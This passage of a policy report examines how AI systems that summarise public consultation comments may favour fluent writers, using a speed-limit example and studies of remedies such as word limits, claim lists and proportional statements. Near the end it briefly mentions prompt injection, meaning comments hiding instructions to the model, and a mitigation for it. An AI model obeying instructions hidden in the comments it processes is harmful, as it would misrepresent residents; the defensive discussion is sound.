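| Carla | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Average ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Geometric mean ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Lowest score ($\alpha \to \infty$) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

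The all-day plan has the higher true average, 0.67 to 0.43, but school hours wins on the predicted scores, 0.60 to 0.47. The model correctly predicts which plan Ben and Carla prefer but underestimates how much they prefer it, which is enough for Anna's one strong preference to outweigh their two.

The Rawlsian rule does not help. The two plans tie on the true scores because each leaves somebody at 0.20. School hours wins clearly on the predicted scores because the model predicts how much Anna dislikes the all-day plan but not that Ben and Carla dislike hers equally. The rule is meant to protect the unhappiest person, but here it protects Anna because her unhappiness is the easiest to predict.

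Using rankings fixes the problem in this example. Ben's predicted scores put the all-day plan first, if only by 0.15, and so do Carla's. In an election, a slight preference counts as much as a strong one, so the all-day plan wins two votes to one.

But a model that predicts only a slight preference may also get its direction wrong. Since Anna votes for school hours, the all-day plan needs both of the other votes. If the model predicts Ben's and Carla's rankings each correctly 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the all-day plan wins only $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the time. The model has to be right about each of them about 71% of the time for the majority to win half the time.

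Equal inaccuracy would do much less damage:

| How often the model reads Ben and Carla correctly | All day wins if the model is always right about Anna | All day wins if it is no better at reading Anna |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 55% |
| 75% | 56% | 66% |
| 90% | 81% | 83% |

When the model predicts each person's vote correctly 60% of the time, the majority still wins more often than not, because some of the wrong predictions about Anna's vote favour it. The majority is likely to lose only when the model predicts Anna's vote more accurately than the others' votes.

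More participants would make this worse. Suppose 200 terse writers want 20 all day and 100 clear writers want school hours. If the model always reads the clear writers correctly but reads the terse ones correctly only 60% of the time, it predicts about 120 votes for all day and 180 for school hours. With this many people, chance has little effect on the result, so the majority loses almost every time. To win, the majority would need the model to read more than 75% of the terse writers correctly.

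The example assumes that the model's mistakes about different people are unrelated, which is doubtful when one model reads similar comments. If it always misread either both Ben and Carla or neither, the all-day plan would win 60% of the time instead of 36%. In a large group, though, a shared misreading could change the predicted votes of a whole block of people.

Nobody has measured whether any of this happens. The example shows how equal votes could produce unequal influence, but it is not evidence that either DeepMind system worked this way. It also leaves out a safeguard in the Habermas Machine. Participants rank several of its chosen statements themselves, so prediction errors matter most for the statements they never see.

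### Uncertainty is not always a mistake

A well-built model could produce the predicted scores in the example. Suppose 60% of people who write a comment like Ben's want 20 all day and 40% want school hours, all equally strongly. Their average scores would be 0.62 for all day and 0.48 for school hours, close to those in the table. A model that predicts these averages is as accurate as it can be from the comment alone.

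Anna's school-hours plan is also the better bet for such a model. Two people who write like this would both want 20 all day only 36% of the time, so Anna would be in the majority in 64% of such groups. Picking her plan is a reasonable response to poor information, but whenever the other two do both want 20 all day, they lose to one person who explained her view better.

This makes the problem hard to solve by changing how the system counts. In their 2026 discussion of the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues suggest that a system could consider a range of possible preferences for each person, and its confidence in each one, then choose the statement with the best expected result. In this example, that method would again give 0.62 and 0.48 and choose Anna's plan. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that such methods do not fully address bias in the reward model itself.

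How much a short comment hides also depends on what the candidates disagree about. If the choice is between a limit of 20 and one of 30, Dev's "Yes to 20" is as informative as Anna's 300 words. Dev may even have an advantage under a scoring rule, because he attaches no conditions. The model might predict that he would love one option and hate the other, while Anna's careful reasons make her look more moderate.

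His comment gives the model almost no basis for predicting whether he would prefer 20 all day or 20 in school hours. Differences like this may mostly decide an election among 16 statements, because one model wrote all of them from the same opinions. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine had no mechanism for making its candidates diverse, beyond preventing exact duplicates. If most of the candidates take the same broad position, the predicted votes decide the details, and the model has only Anna's views on those details.

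That might be fair if Dev left out the details because he does not care about them. He would then lose nothing from a wrong prediction, and Anna, who does care, would be the right person to decide. It is unfair if he cares but did not know that the choice would depend on school hours. The model cannot determine which is true from his comment.

### Are some people harder to predict?

Tessler and colleagues warn that unless reward models are equally accurate for everyone, the result may unfairly favour people who are more articulate or better represented. They add that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who normally use non-standard English or another language. They cite studies of how language models handle dialect, but give no figures for the Habermas Machine.

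The best evidence on dialect comes from Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 4 points for African American Language. It dropped for all 17 models they tested, by up to 7 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model scored two replies to someone asking for their partner's iPhone PIN. It scored the refusal higher when the exchange was in mainstream English, but the reply that gave out the PIN higher when the exchange was in African American Language.

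In the three-person example, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 76% for Ben and Carla would reduce the all-day plan's chances from 64% to 58%. That is a real disadvantage, though much smaller than the one in the invented figures. The estimate is rough, because these were general reward models and the researchers used rule-based software to translate the chatbot's replies as well as the users' requests. Speakers of the dialect who checked part of the method found that the translations preserved meaning well but sounded only moderately natural, so some of the drop may come from odd phrasing.

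The available evidence suggests, however, that models generally predict people's ratings better from short responses. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) tested how well language models could guess a person's rating of an experience from their written account of it. It used four setups, each covering about 10,000 responses. In three, the model guessed the exact rating most often for the shortest responses, those under 500 characters. In one of these three, it was right for 41% of the shortest responses, 32% of those with 500 to 999 characters, and 29% of those with 1,000 to 1,999. In the fourth setup, it was slightly less accurate for the shortest responses than for longer ones. In all four, the guess was within one point of the true rating most often when the response was short.

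This result is a reason not to assume that writing more always makes a person's view easier to predict. Somebody who writes "terrible service" has probably given a low rating, while a long response may describe a mixed experience that is harder to reduce to a number. But the test did not compare short and long versions of the same response, so the difference may come from what people had to say rather than how much they wrote. Its shortest band also includes texts of around 80 words, longer than the average opinion in the Habermas Machine experiments, so the results don't distinguish three-word comments from full paragraphs. Predicting the rating that a text describes is also easier than predicting what its writer would think of a new proposal.

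Other recent tests measure how much a person's own words help a model predict their preferences. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data from 1,396 people who had described in writing what they wanted from an AI system and then rated replies from several models. A statistical model with no information about the individual put pairs of replies in the right order 65.8% of the time. Adding people's written wishes raised this by 0.06 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The most helpful personal information, the feedback people had written about their other conversations, added only 0.13 points. A better general model, still with no personal information, added 1.11 points.

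These gains are tiny, but an opinion about Mill Road may be more informative. People largely agree about what makes a good chatbot reply, so personal information adds little, whereas residents disagree about speed limits and their comments address the question directly. The 0.47-point gap in the exclusion test suggests that individual opinions matter much more in the Mill Road case.

The same study suggests that being specific is more useful than stating general values. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length when they rated later replies. Their rankings of seven broad priorities, such as factual accuracy or creativity, did not reveal this preference. If comments on public policy work the same way, "20 at all hours, including weekends" would be more useful to a reward model than a page about the importance of safe and liveable streets.

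Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Personalized RewardBench* that reward models have trouble working out what an individual wants. They built 2,830 pairs of good answers in which only one answer met a particular user's needs. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked that answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, without any information about the user. The researchers think it did better than chance because what one person wants overlaps with what most people like.

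Giving models up to ten of the user's past questions made them less accurate. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, which had not prepared them to use past questions. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when another model first turned the questions into a list of things the user probably cared about. Models given the user's actual criteria were almost always right.

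Checking an answer against known wishes is therefore easy, but inferring those wishes from what a person has written is hard. A vague comment would make it harder, which is the weakness illustrated by the three-person example. Special training can help. According to Tessler and colleagues, the Habermas Machine's small reward model, trained on people's opinions and rankings, made better predictions than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general model. Newer general models may have closed that gap, but even a perfect reader could not tell from "Yes to 20" what Dev thinks about school hours.

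## What could correct unequal influence, and what does each remedy cost?

Suppose a council runs a rewriting test and finds that its synthesizer gives Anna more prominence when her comment is 300 words long than when it is 20. The council could limit how much people write, change how the model reads their comments, have residents vote on short statements, or let them correct the draft. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, but against other imbalances, such as speaking order or political side. No published test appears to show that any of them reduces the effect of writing style on a synthesis of real opinions, so the case for each remedy rests partly on reasoning about how it works.

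### Limiting length

A word limit is the easiest remedy. If nobody on Mill Road could write more than 50 words, Anna's share of the text would fall from 92% to 65%. The limit would probably help, given the earlier results on the Qwen models and the AI agents' budget discussions, but nobody appears to have measured its effect on a synthesis.

A word limit doesn't correct for differences in vocabulary, confidence or dialect, and it may favour skilled writers, because fitting three reasons into 50 words takes practice. It also has to apply to each person's total, since anyone can send six short comments instead of one long one. Setting a minimum length to draw more from terse writers would be worse, because it would exclude some of them. A follow-up question, such as "At all hours, or only in school hours?", would get the missing information from a terse writer like Dev without asking him for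 a long comment.

### Reducing comments to lists of claims

A model could turn each comment into a plain list of claims and pass only the lists to the synthesizer. This removes padding, spelling mistakes and most of the tone. The council could also cap the number of claims per person, so that people who make many points don't fill the synthesis.

Suppose the cap is two. Anna's list is "20 in school hours only", "an all-day limit would slow the number 7 bus" and "nobody would enforce it at night", and the software keeps the first two. Ewa also made the point about buses, so it would have been kept without Anna. Nobody else raised the point about enforcement, so it is lost. If the police had just told the council that they don't patrol after eight in the evening, the cap would have removed the one comment that should have changed the plan.

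Asking Anna to choose her two most important claims would help, but she may not know what the police said. Exempting claims that nobody else made would save the point about enforcement, but it would also reward people for inventing unusual claims. The council would do better to count each resident once towards "most residents want" and list every distinct reason for officials, however many came from one person.

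Summarising lists of key points instead of full texts doesn't by itself guarantee better coverage. Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*, gave four models sets of ten news articles and counted how many questions about the articles each summary could answer. When the models worked from lists, Claude 3 Sonnet's score rose from 48% to 57%, but GPT-4o's fell from 55% to 54%. On a larger set of questions, three of the four models did slightly worse with lists. Extracting the key points can also introduce errors, such as misreading dialect or turning "may be late" into "will be late".

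Lists make it easy to leave out who is speaking. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, found that models summarised the same comment less faithfully when it was attributed to a street vendor than to a financial analyst. The difference came from the label, not the writing style, so removing job titles before the synthesis would prevent it. The drawback is that a person's job may be relevant, as when a transport engineer comments on bus timetables, so the council should keep such details in a separate field that officials can check.

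### Helping people write

The council could help Anna's neighbours write more like her instead of making her comment plainer. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, had people write mock comments on a proposed US regulation with or without a language model's help. People with help found the writing easier, and reviewers rated their comments higher, whatever the writer's education.

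But the help did not benefit less educated people more than others. If everyone uses it, everyone's comments improve and the gap stays. The help could still matter where officials ignore comments below a certain standard, because more people would meet it. Participants also did not report understanding the policy any better. Arsenault and Kreps write in their own account of the study that education remained the strongest predictor of understanding. A resident who submits a fluent comment but poorly understands the proposal may be easier to misrepresent than one who writes clumsily about something they know.

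Polished writing may also do little for its author once everyone can produce it. Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool ten weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared the countries before and after the launch. With the tool available, the median petition grew by 55 words, from about 110, and its reading level rose by one and a half school grades. The share of petitions that reached ten signatures fell by 4.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 7.7). Longer and more complex petitions had tended to do better before the tool arrived, but that link weakened once anyone could produce them. The readers were people, though, and a language model might still reward polish.

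The larger drawback is that a writing tool can change what people say. In the experiment on essays about money and happiness described earlier, people who relied heavily on the model also rated the results as less creative and much less in their own voice, while people who used it only for information or advice did not. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also reports a test in which models edited student essays from 2021. One student had concluded that since the "perks" of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, perhaps America was not ready for them. A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and deleted "perhaps".

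In the same study, model-written essays had about half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves. On Mill Road, the same change turns "my kids cross there" into "pedestrian safety is a concern". A safer tool would ask Ben questions without changing his sentences, or suggest spelling corrections for him to accept one at a time.

### Telling the model to be fair

The council could leave the comments as they are and change the instruction. Asking for equal attention did not help in the parliamentary study, but a more specific instruction might. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) had models first count the texts on each side and then write a summary that reflected the count. They tested this on product reviews and political tweets.

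The gains were small and uneven. When GPT-4o mini also reasoned step by step, the share of summaries that failed a fairness check fell from 55% to 51%. The simplest version of the instruction made the smallest model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, less fair on all four measures. These tests measured the balance between opposing sides and did not vary how well either side wrote. Counting should still reduce the influence of length, because a model that has just written "three of five want 20 all day" is less likely to open with Anna's plan. If the council asks residents to tick a box, ordinary software can count the answers more reliably than a language model can.

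### Summarising each person separately

Cunningham and colleagues tested a more thorough change on 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates. To measure how well a summary covered a speaker, they had another model reconstruct that person's speech using only the summary, and compared the reconstruction with the original. The score dropped if the summary ignored a speaker or attributed the speech to somebody else. Three people who checked a sample of reconstructions found them 96% accurate.

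The researchers compared the single prompt with two other designs. In the first, described earlier, the model summarised each speech and then merged the summaries. The second added a step before the merge, in which the model collected all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals into four separate summaries. The table gives the scores implied by the researchers' fitted curves for two of the five models.

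| Model and design | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, single prompt | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, each speech, then merge | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with the extra step | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Phi-4, single prompt | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, each speech, then merge | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4, with the extra step | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

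Most of the improvement came from the extra step. Without it, Phi-4 covered the last speaker far better than before but still barely covered the middle one, so summarising people separately can make an imbalance worse if the merging step has its own bias. With the extra step, Phi-4 covered everyone about equally but poorly. Sonnet's coverage improved partly because it gave the first speakers less prominence. A council that switched to this design should expect some people to lose prominence too.

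The gap between languages remained even when the model worked from official English translations. Phi-4's summaries favoured left-of-centre parties, but this became visible only once the model left out fewer speakers. Cunningham and colleagues did not test length, fluency or confidence. Collecting all the positions in one place should help somebody like Dev, whose comment only states a position, provided the merging step also receives a count of how many people hold each one.

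### Choosing claims for variety

After extracting key points from the news articles, Padmakumar and colleagues used a determinantal point process to choose which ones to summarise. This is a statistical method for picking a set of items that differ from one another. It starts with a table $L$ of how similar each pair of claims is, and the probability of choosing a set $K$ is

$$P(K) \propto \det(L_K)$$

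where $L_K$ is the part of the table that covers the claims in $K$. For two claims with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$. If Ben's and Carla's requests for a 20 limit have a similarity of 0.9, that pair gets 0.19. If Ben's request and Ewa's wish to keep 30 have a similarity of 0.3, that pair gets 0.91 and is almost five times as likely.

The method gave the best coverage with all four models on the original questions.

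| Model | Single prompt | A model picks the key points | Determinantal selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 57% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 48% | 54% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 34% | 37% |

It also made some models less prone to favour articles at the start or end of the prompt. The newer GPT-4o gained only three points, so current models may benefit even less.

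For a public consultation, the method has a serious flaw. It treats agreement as repetition, so three residents who want the same thing count for little more than one. Anna made three different claims, so a varied selection of five claims from Mill Road could easily include all three of hers, Ewa's, and one to represent Ben, Carla and Dev together. The method is therefore good for building the list of reasons for officials but bad for reporting what residents want. It does at least ignore padding, because repeating a claim doesn't make it more likely to be selected twice.

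### Training the model

Training could lead a model to treat groups fairly without being instructed to. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) describes a training method called FairPO. The model first summarises a set of texts, and software works out which group the summary covers best and which it covers worst. The model then writes two more summaries, one with some of the best-covered group's texts removed and one with some of the worst-covered group's texts removed. The fairest of the three summaries becomes an example to imitate, and the least fair becomes one to avoid. Training gives extra weight to examples that counteract the model's recent slant.

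In tests on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using product reviews and tweets, FairPO reduced the systematic slant across many summaries by 62% to 73%, but reduced the unevenness within individual summaries by only 12% to 21%. The second figure matters more to a council, which will publish only one summary and can't rely on others to balance it. People who compared 30 pairs of summaries found FairPO's fairer in 18 and those from ordinary preference training fairer in 9. FairPO did not noticeably reduce quality. By contrast, telling Gemma 2 about the balance of opinion in its prompt made its summaries fairer, but a judge model rated them much less fluent and relevant.

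FairPO needs a label for every text, and the researchers used sentiment, ideology and stance. A developer could label comments as long or short instead, but equal coverage would be the wrong target if the long comments contain more reasons. A better approach would be to train on pairs of inputs that differ only in how one comment is worded, and to reward the model for producing the same synthesis from both. Nobody appears to have tried this, and most councils couldn't, because they rent a model and cannot retrain it.

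### Voting on short statements

Polis, an open-source platform known for its use in Taiwan, avoids most of the problem by not merging prose. Participants see one statement at a time, of at most 140 characters, and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements, and the software groups people who vote alike. Anna's 20-word version, at 99 characters, would fit, but the platform asks for one idea per statement, so she would have to split it into three. Ben could then agree with the statement about the bus and disagree with the one about school hours, which no synthesizer could have learned from his comment.

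Each vote counts the same however the voter writes, but the organiser and the software still affect the result. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations with almost 6.9 million votes. The organiser writes the opening statements and decides which new ones to accept. The software gives some statements priority and can report only two to five groups of voters. Participants had access to less than half of the statements eventually written, so many voters could miss a statement added late. The exported groups also can't be reproduced from the votes alone, because each calculation starts from the previous one. Gelauff advises organisers to analyse the data again after voting closes.

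Gelauff did not examine whether well-written statements win more agreement. They might, because people find a clear sentence easier to support. A good writer could then shape the options but would still have only one vote on each. The main drawback is that voting leaves out people's reasons and conditions. A tally of agreement with "Make it 20" doesn't show what people are worried about.

### Choosing a proportional set of statements

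Gelauff also describes a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which people felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm than by one from Polis. Social-choice algorithms of this kind select statements as if electing a committee. Generative social choice extends the idea by letting a language model write candidate statements, so the result can include statements that no participant submitted.

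Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, introduced the method with a fixed number of statements. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, replaced that number with a word budget. If $n$ people share a budget of $B$ words, each controls $B/n$ of them, and a statement of $c$ words needs at least $cn/B$ supporters, rounded up. The algorithm then works as follows:

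1. Start with the highest level of agreement on the rating scale.
2. Have a model write the statement, within a given length, that the most remaining people would support at that level.
3. Have a model predict each remaining person's agreement with it.
4. If enough people support it to pay for its length, add it to the set and remove that many of its strongest supporters.
5. If not, try a greater length, and after that a lower level of agreement. Repeat until nobody remains.

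In a 40-word summary, each Mill Road resident controls eight words. Ben, Carla and Dev could combine their shares to include "Set a limit of 20 at all hours, because children cross the road here and drivers go too fast at present." That sentence has 21 words, so it requires three supporters. Anna could include "Make it 20 in school hours only", and Ewa could include "Keep 30, because buses already run late." Anna, who wrote 300 words, gets the same space as Dev, who wrote three. But her reasons no longer fit, so a council that used this method would still need a separate list of them.

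The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let $\omega(i)$ be the statement that the algorithm assigns to person $i$, and $u_i$ that person's rating of a statement. If the model's answers are perfect, there is no group $S$, statement $\alpha$ and rating $\theta$ for which

$$|S| \ge \left\lceil \frac{c(\alpha)\,n}{B} \right\rceil, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \quad \text{for everyone in } S$$

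If a group is large enough to be entitled to a statement, and all its members rate some statement highly, they can't all be left with statements they rate lower. This is stricter than ordinary justified representation because each statement must also represent its proper share of people. A set of statements that gave equal space to nine people on one side and one on the other could pass the ordinary test but would fail this one.

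The guarantee still depends on predicted agreement, and Boehmer and colleagues prove how it weakens when the model makes mistakes. If predictions can be wrong by up to $\beta$ points, the algorithm may leave a group with statements that its members rate up to $2\beta$ points too low, and no algorithm using the same predictions can guarantee better. Errors in writing the candidate statements weaken the guarantee further. If the model finds statements with only 80% of the support the best ones would have, a group must be 25% larger before the guarantee covers it.

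Here $\beta$ is the model's largest error in predicting anyone's ratings. Suppose the model predicts Anna's ratings to within half a point on a six-point scale but can be off by two points for terse writers. Then $2\beta$ is 4, and the guarantee rules out almost nothing, although Anna would probably do fine in practice. An equal share of the budget does not help Dev if the model uses it on something he doesn't want.

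In the trial by Fish and colleagues, 100 Americans described their views on abortion policy and the system produced five statements. Another 100 people, who had not contributed views, then rated the statement that the system matched to them, and 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". According to Boehmer and colleagues, the system also used detailed surveys in which participants rated example statements, so it did not have to infer their views from prose alone.

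Boehmer and colleagues' own system uses only free text. On three sets of drug reviews and one set of suggestions for the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, its statements scored an average of 3.4 to 3.9 out of 6, against 2.8 to 3.1 for statements from a single prompt. But GPT-4o both wrote the statements and predicted the ratings, although with different prompts. If it misread some kinds of writer, the evaluation could repeat the system's mistake. Neither team tested writing style.

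### Letting contributors correct the result

The remaining remedies come after the synthesis. One is to let contributors criticise the draft. Critiques changed the Habermas Machine's statements, but they are also written, so someone who had less influence the first time because of how they wrote could have less influence again for the same reason.

Correcting a prediction takes less skill. The council could ask Dev, "We think you would put school hours first and all day second. Is that right?" He would only have to tap "no", and his answer would change the winner of the five-person election at the start of this report.

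The difficulty is getting people to reply. Habermolt, a platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, lets people edit anything their agent has written and emails them each week about an action by the agent that may have misrepresented them. Low and colleagues report that only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. In the three-person example from the previous section, with a model that is right about Ben and Carla 60% of the time, correcting that share (9%) of the wrong predictions would raise the majority's chance of winning from 36% to only 40%. Correcting half of them would raise it to 64%. A single question on the screen where people submit their comments would probably get far more answers than an email a week later.

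Publishing an audit lets outsiders find mistakes that contributors miss. *When Models Disagree* (2026) proposes having several models categorise the same comments and sending those on which they disagree to human reviewers. It tested this on 1,260 comments on a US Department of Agriculture proposal. The method would catch a garbled comment that the models interpret differently, but not one they all misread in the same way, which is a real risk with dialect. Schneier on Security's *AI Could Shore Up Democracy* suggests looking for comments that fit none of the main clusters, which might have picked up some of the Canadian critics' comments. Neither check measures the effect of style. To measure that, the audit would have to include a small rewriting test on the council's own comments.

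### Padding, exaggeration and mass submissions

Once people know how a council weighs comments, some will write to suit the method. They can pad a comment if length counts, or split it into ten if the council counts comments. Exaggeration works when a system adds up predicted scores, because someone who claims that a plan would ruin their life lowers the plan's score. Rankings limit that, since an option can go no lower than last place. A proportional set of statements can be gamed more subtly. If Ben expects other people's words to cover "20 at all hours", he could understate his support for it and keep his eight words for another cause he favors.

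AI makes all of this easier. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants recruited through an online platform said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. Most were presumably saving effort, but a campaign could use the same tools to send a thousand differently worded comments from invented people.

Filtering out similar comments is a poor defence. On Change.org, the AI tool made petitions 9% more alike, so a filter might remove comments from real residents who had accepted AI help, while a campaign could ask its model for more variety. Filtering by quality is no better, because officials can no longer rely on fluency as a sign of competence. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) describes research by Mathijs De Vaan and colleagues on scientific papers. Among papers that people wrote themselves,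 poor writing went with poorer research, but among those written with AI, polished and complex prose often went with work that journals did not accept.

A limit of one submission per verified person protects a consultation best. Even voting platforms need this, and Gelauff had to discard two Polis conversations because of doubts about their votes. But some residents will not take part if they have to prove who they are. Boehmer and colleagues warn of a different attack, in which a comment contains hidden instructions to the model. A council can reduce that risk by having the model process each comment separately and fill in a fixed form, so that one comment is less likely to affect how the model treats the rest.

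### AI delegates

If AI agents wrote everyone's comments, differences in fluency would largely disappear. In Habermolt, an early example, an agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join new discussions without asking the user first.

The agents' opinions sounded alike. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average cosine similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions in the same discussion that agents wrote after interviewing their users about the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Opinions from agents that users ran on their own software were just as similar, at 0.747, so the cause was probably not one model's habits. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with,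 but the gap is large enough to be worrying.

Delegation may therefore trade one kind of unequal influence for another. Anna would no longer gain from her prose, but the model writing for all five residents could influence every opinion at once. If its writing slightly favoured part-time speed limits, the council might receive five fluent comments supporting a limit only during school hours and see a consensus. The interview is the part of delegation worth keeping, because a few questions about Mill Road would let Dev say what he thinks about a school-hours limit. The council could use his answers directly instead of having an agent turn them into an essay.

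### A practical order of work

With five comments, an official should simply read them. For a consultation with hundreds or thousands, these steps combine the cheaper remedies and rely as little as possible on a model's reading of anyone's prose:

1. Ask everyone the same closed questions before the text box. For Mill Road, these would cover the preferred limit, the hours it should apply, a ranking of the main options, and whether the person lives on the road or uses the bus.
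2. Accept one submission per person. Set a generous maximum length and no minimum, and ask one follow-up question when an answer is unclear. Offer spelling suggestions but not rewriting.
3. Calculate levels of support from the closed answers with ordinary software. Give the model those figures and forbid it to estimate its own.
4. Remove names and job titles, then have the model list the reasons in each comment separately, without a cap. Merge duplicates, keep a count of people beside each reason, and have somebody check a sample against the originals, including plenty of short comments and any in dialect.
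5. Have the model write the synthesis from the figures and the list of reasons. Keep the reasons that only one person gave in an appendix.
6. Before publishing, shorten a few dozen long comments without dropping any reasons, lengthen some short ones without adding any, and run everything again several times in different orders. If prominence follows length, fix the process before anyone sees the result.
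7. Show contributors the draft next to what the system recorded as their position, with a button to correct it. Recalculate if enough people use it.
8. Publish the instructions, the counts, the test results and, where people have agreed, the comments.

Steps 1 and 3 probably matter most, because they establish who wants what before the model writes anything. They work only when the council knows in advance which options to ask about. If half the residents want a pedestrian crossing instead, that will appear only in the free text, and the council will have to ask everyone about it in a second round.
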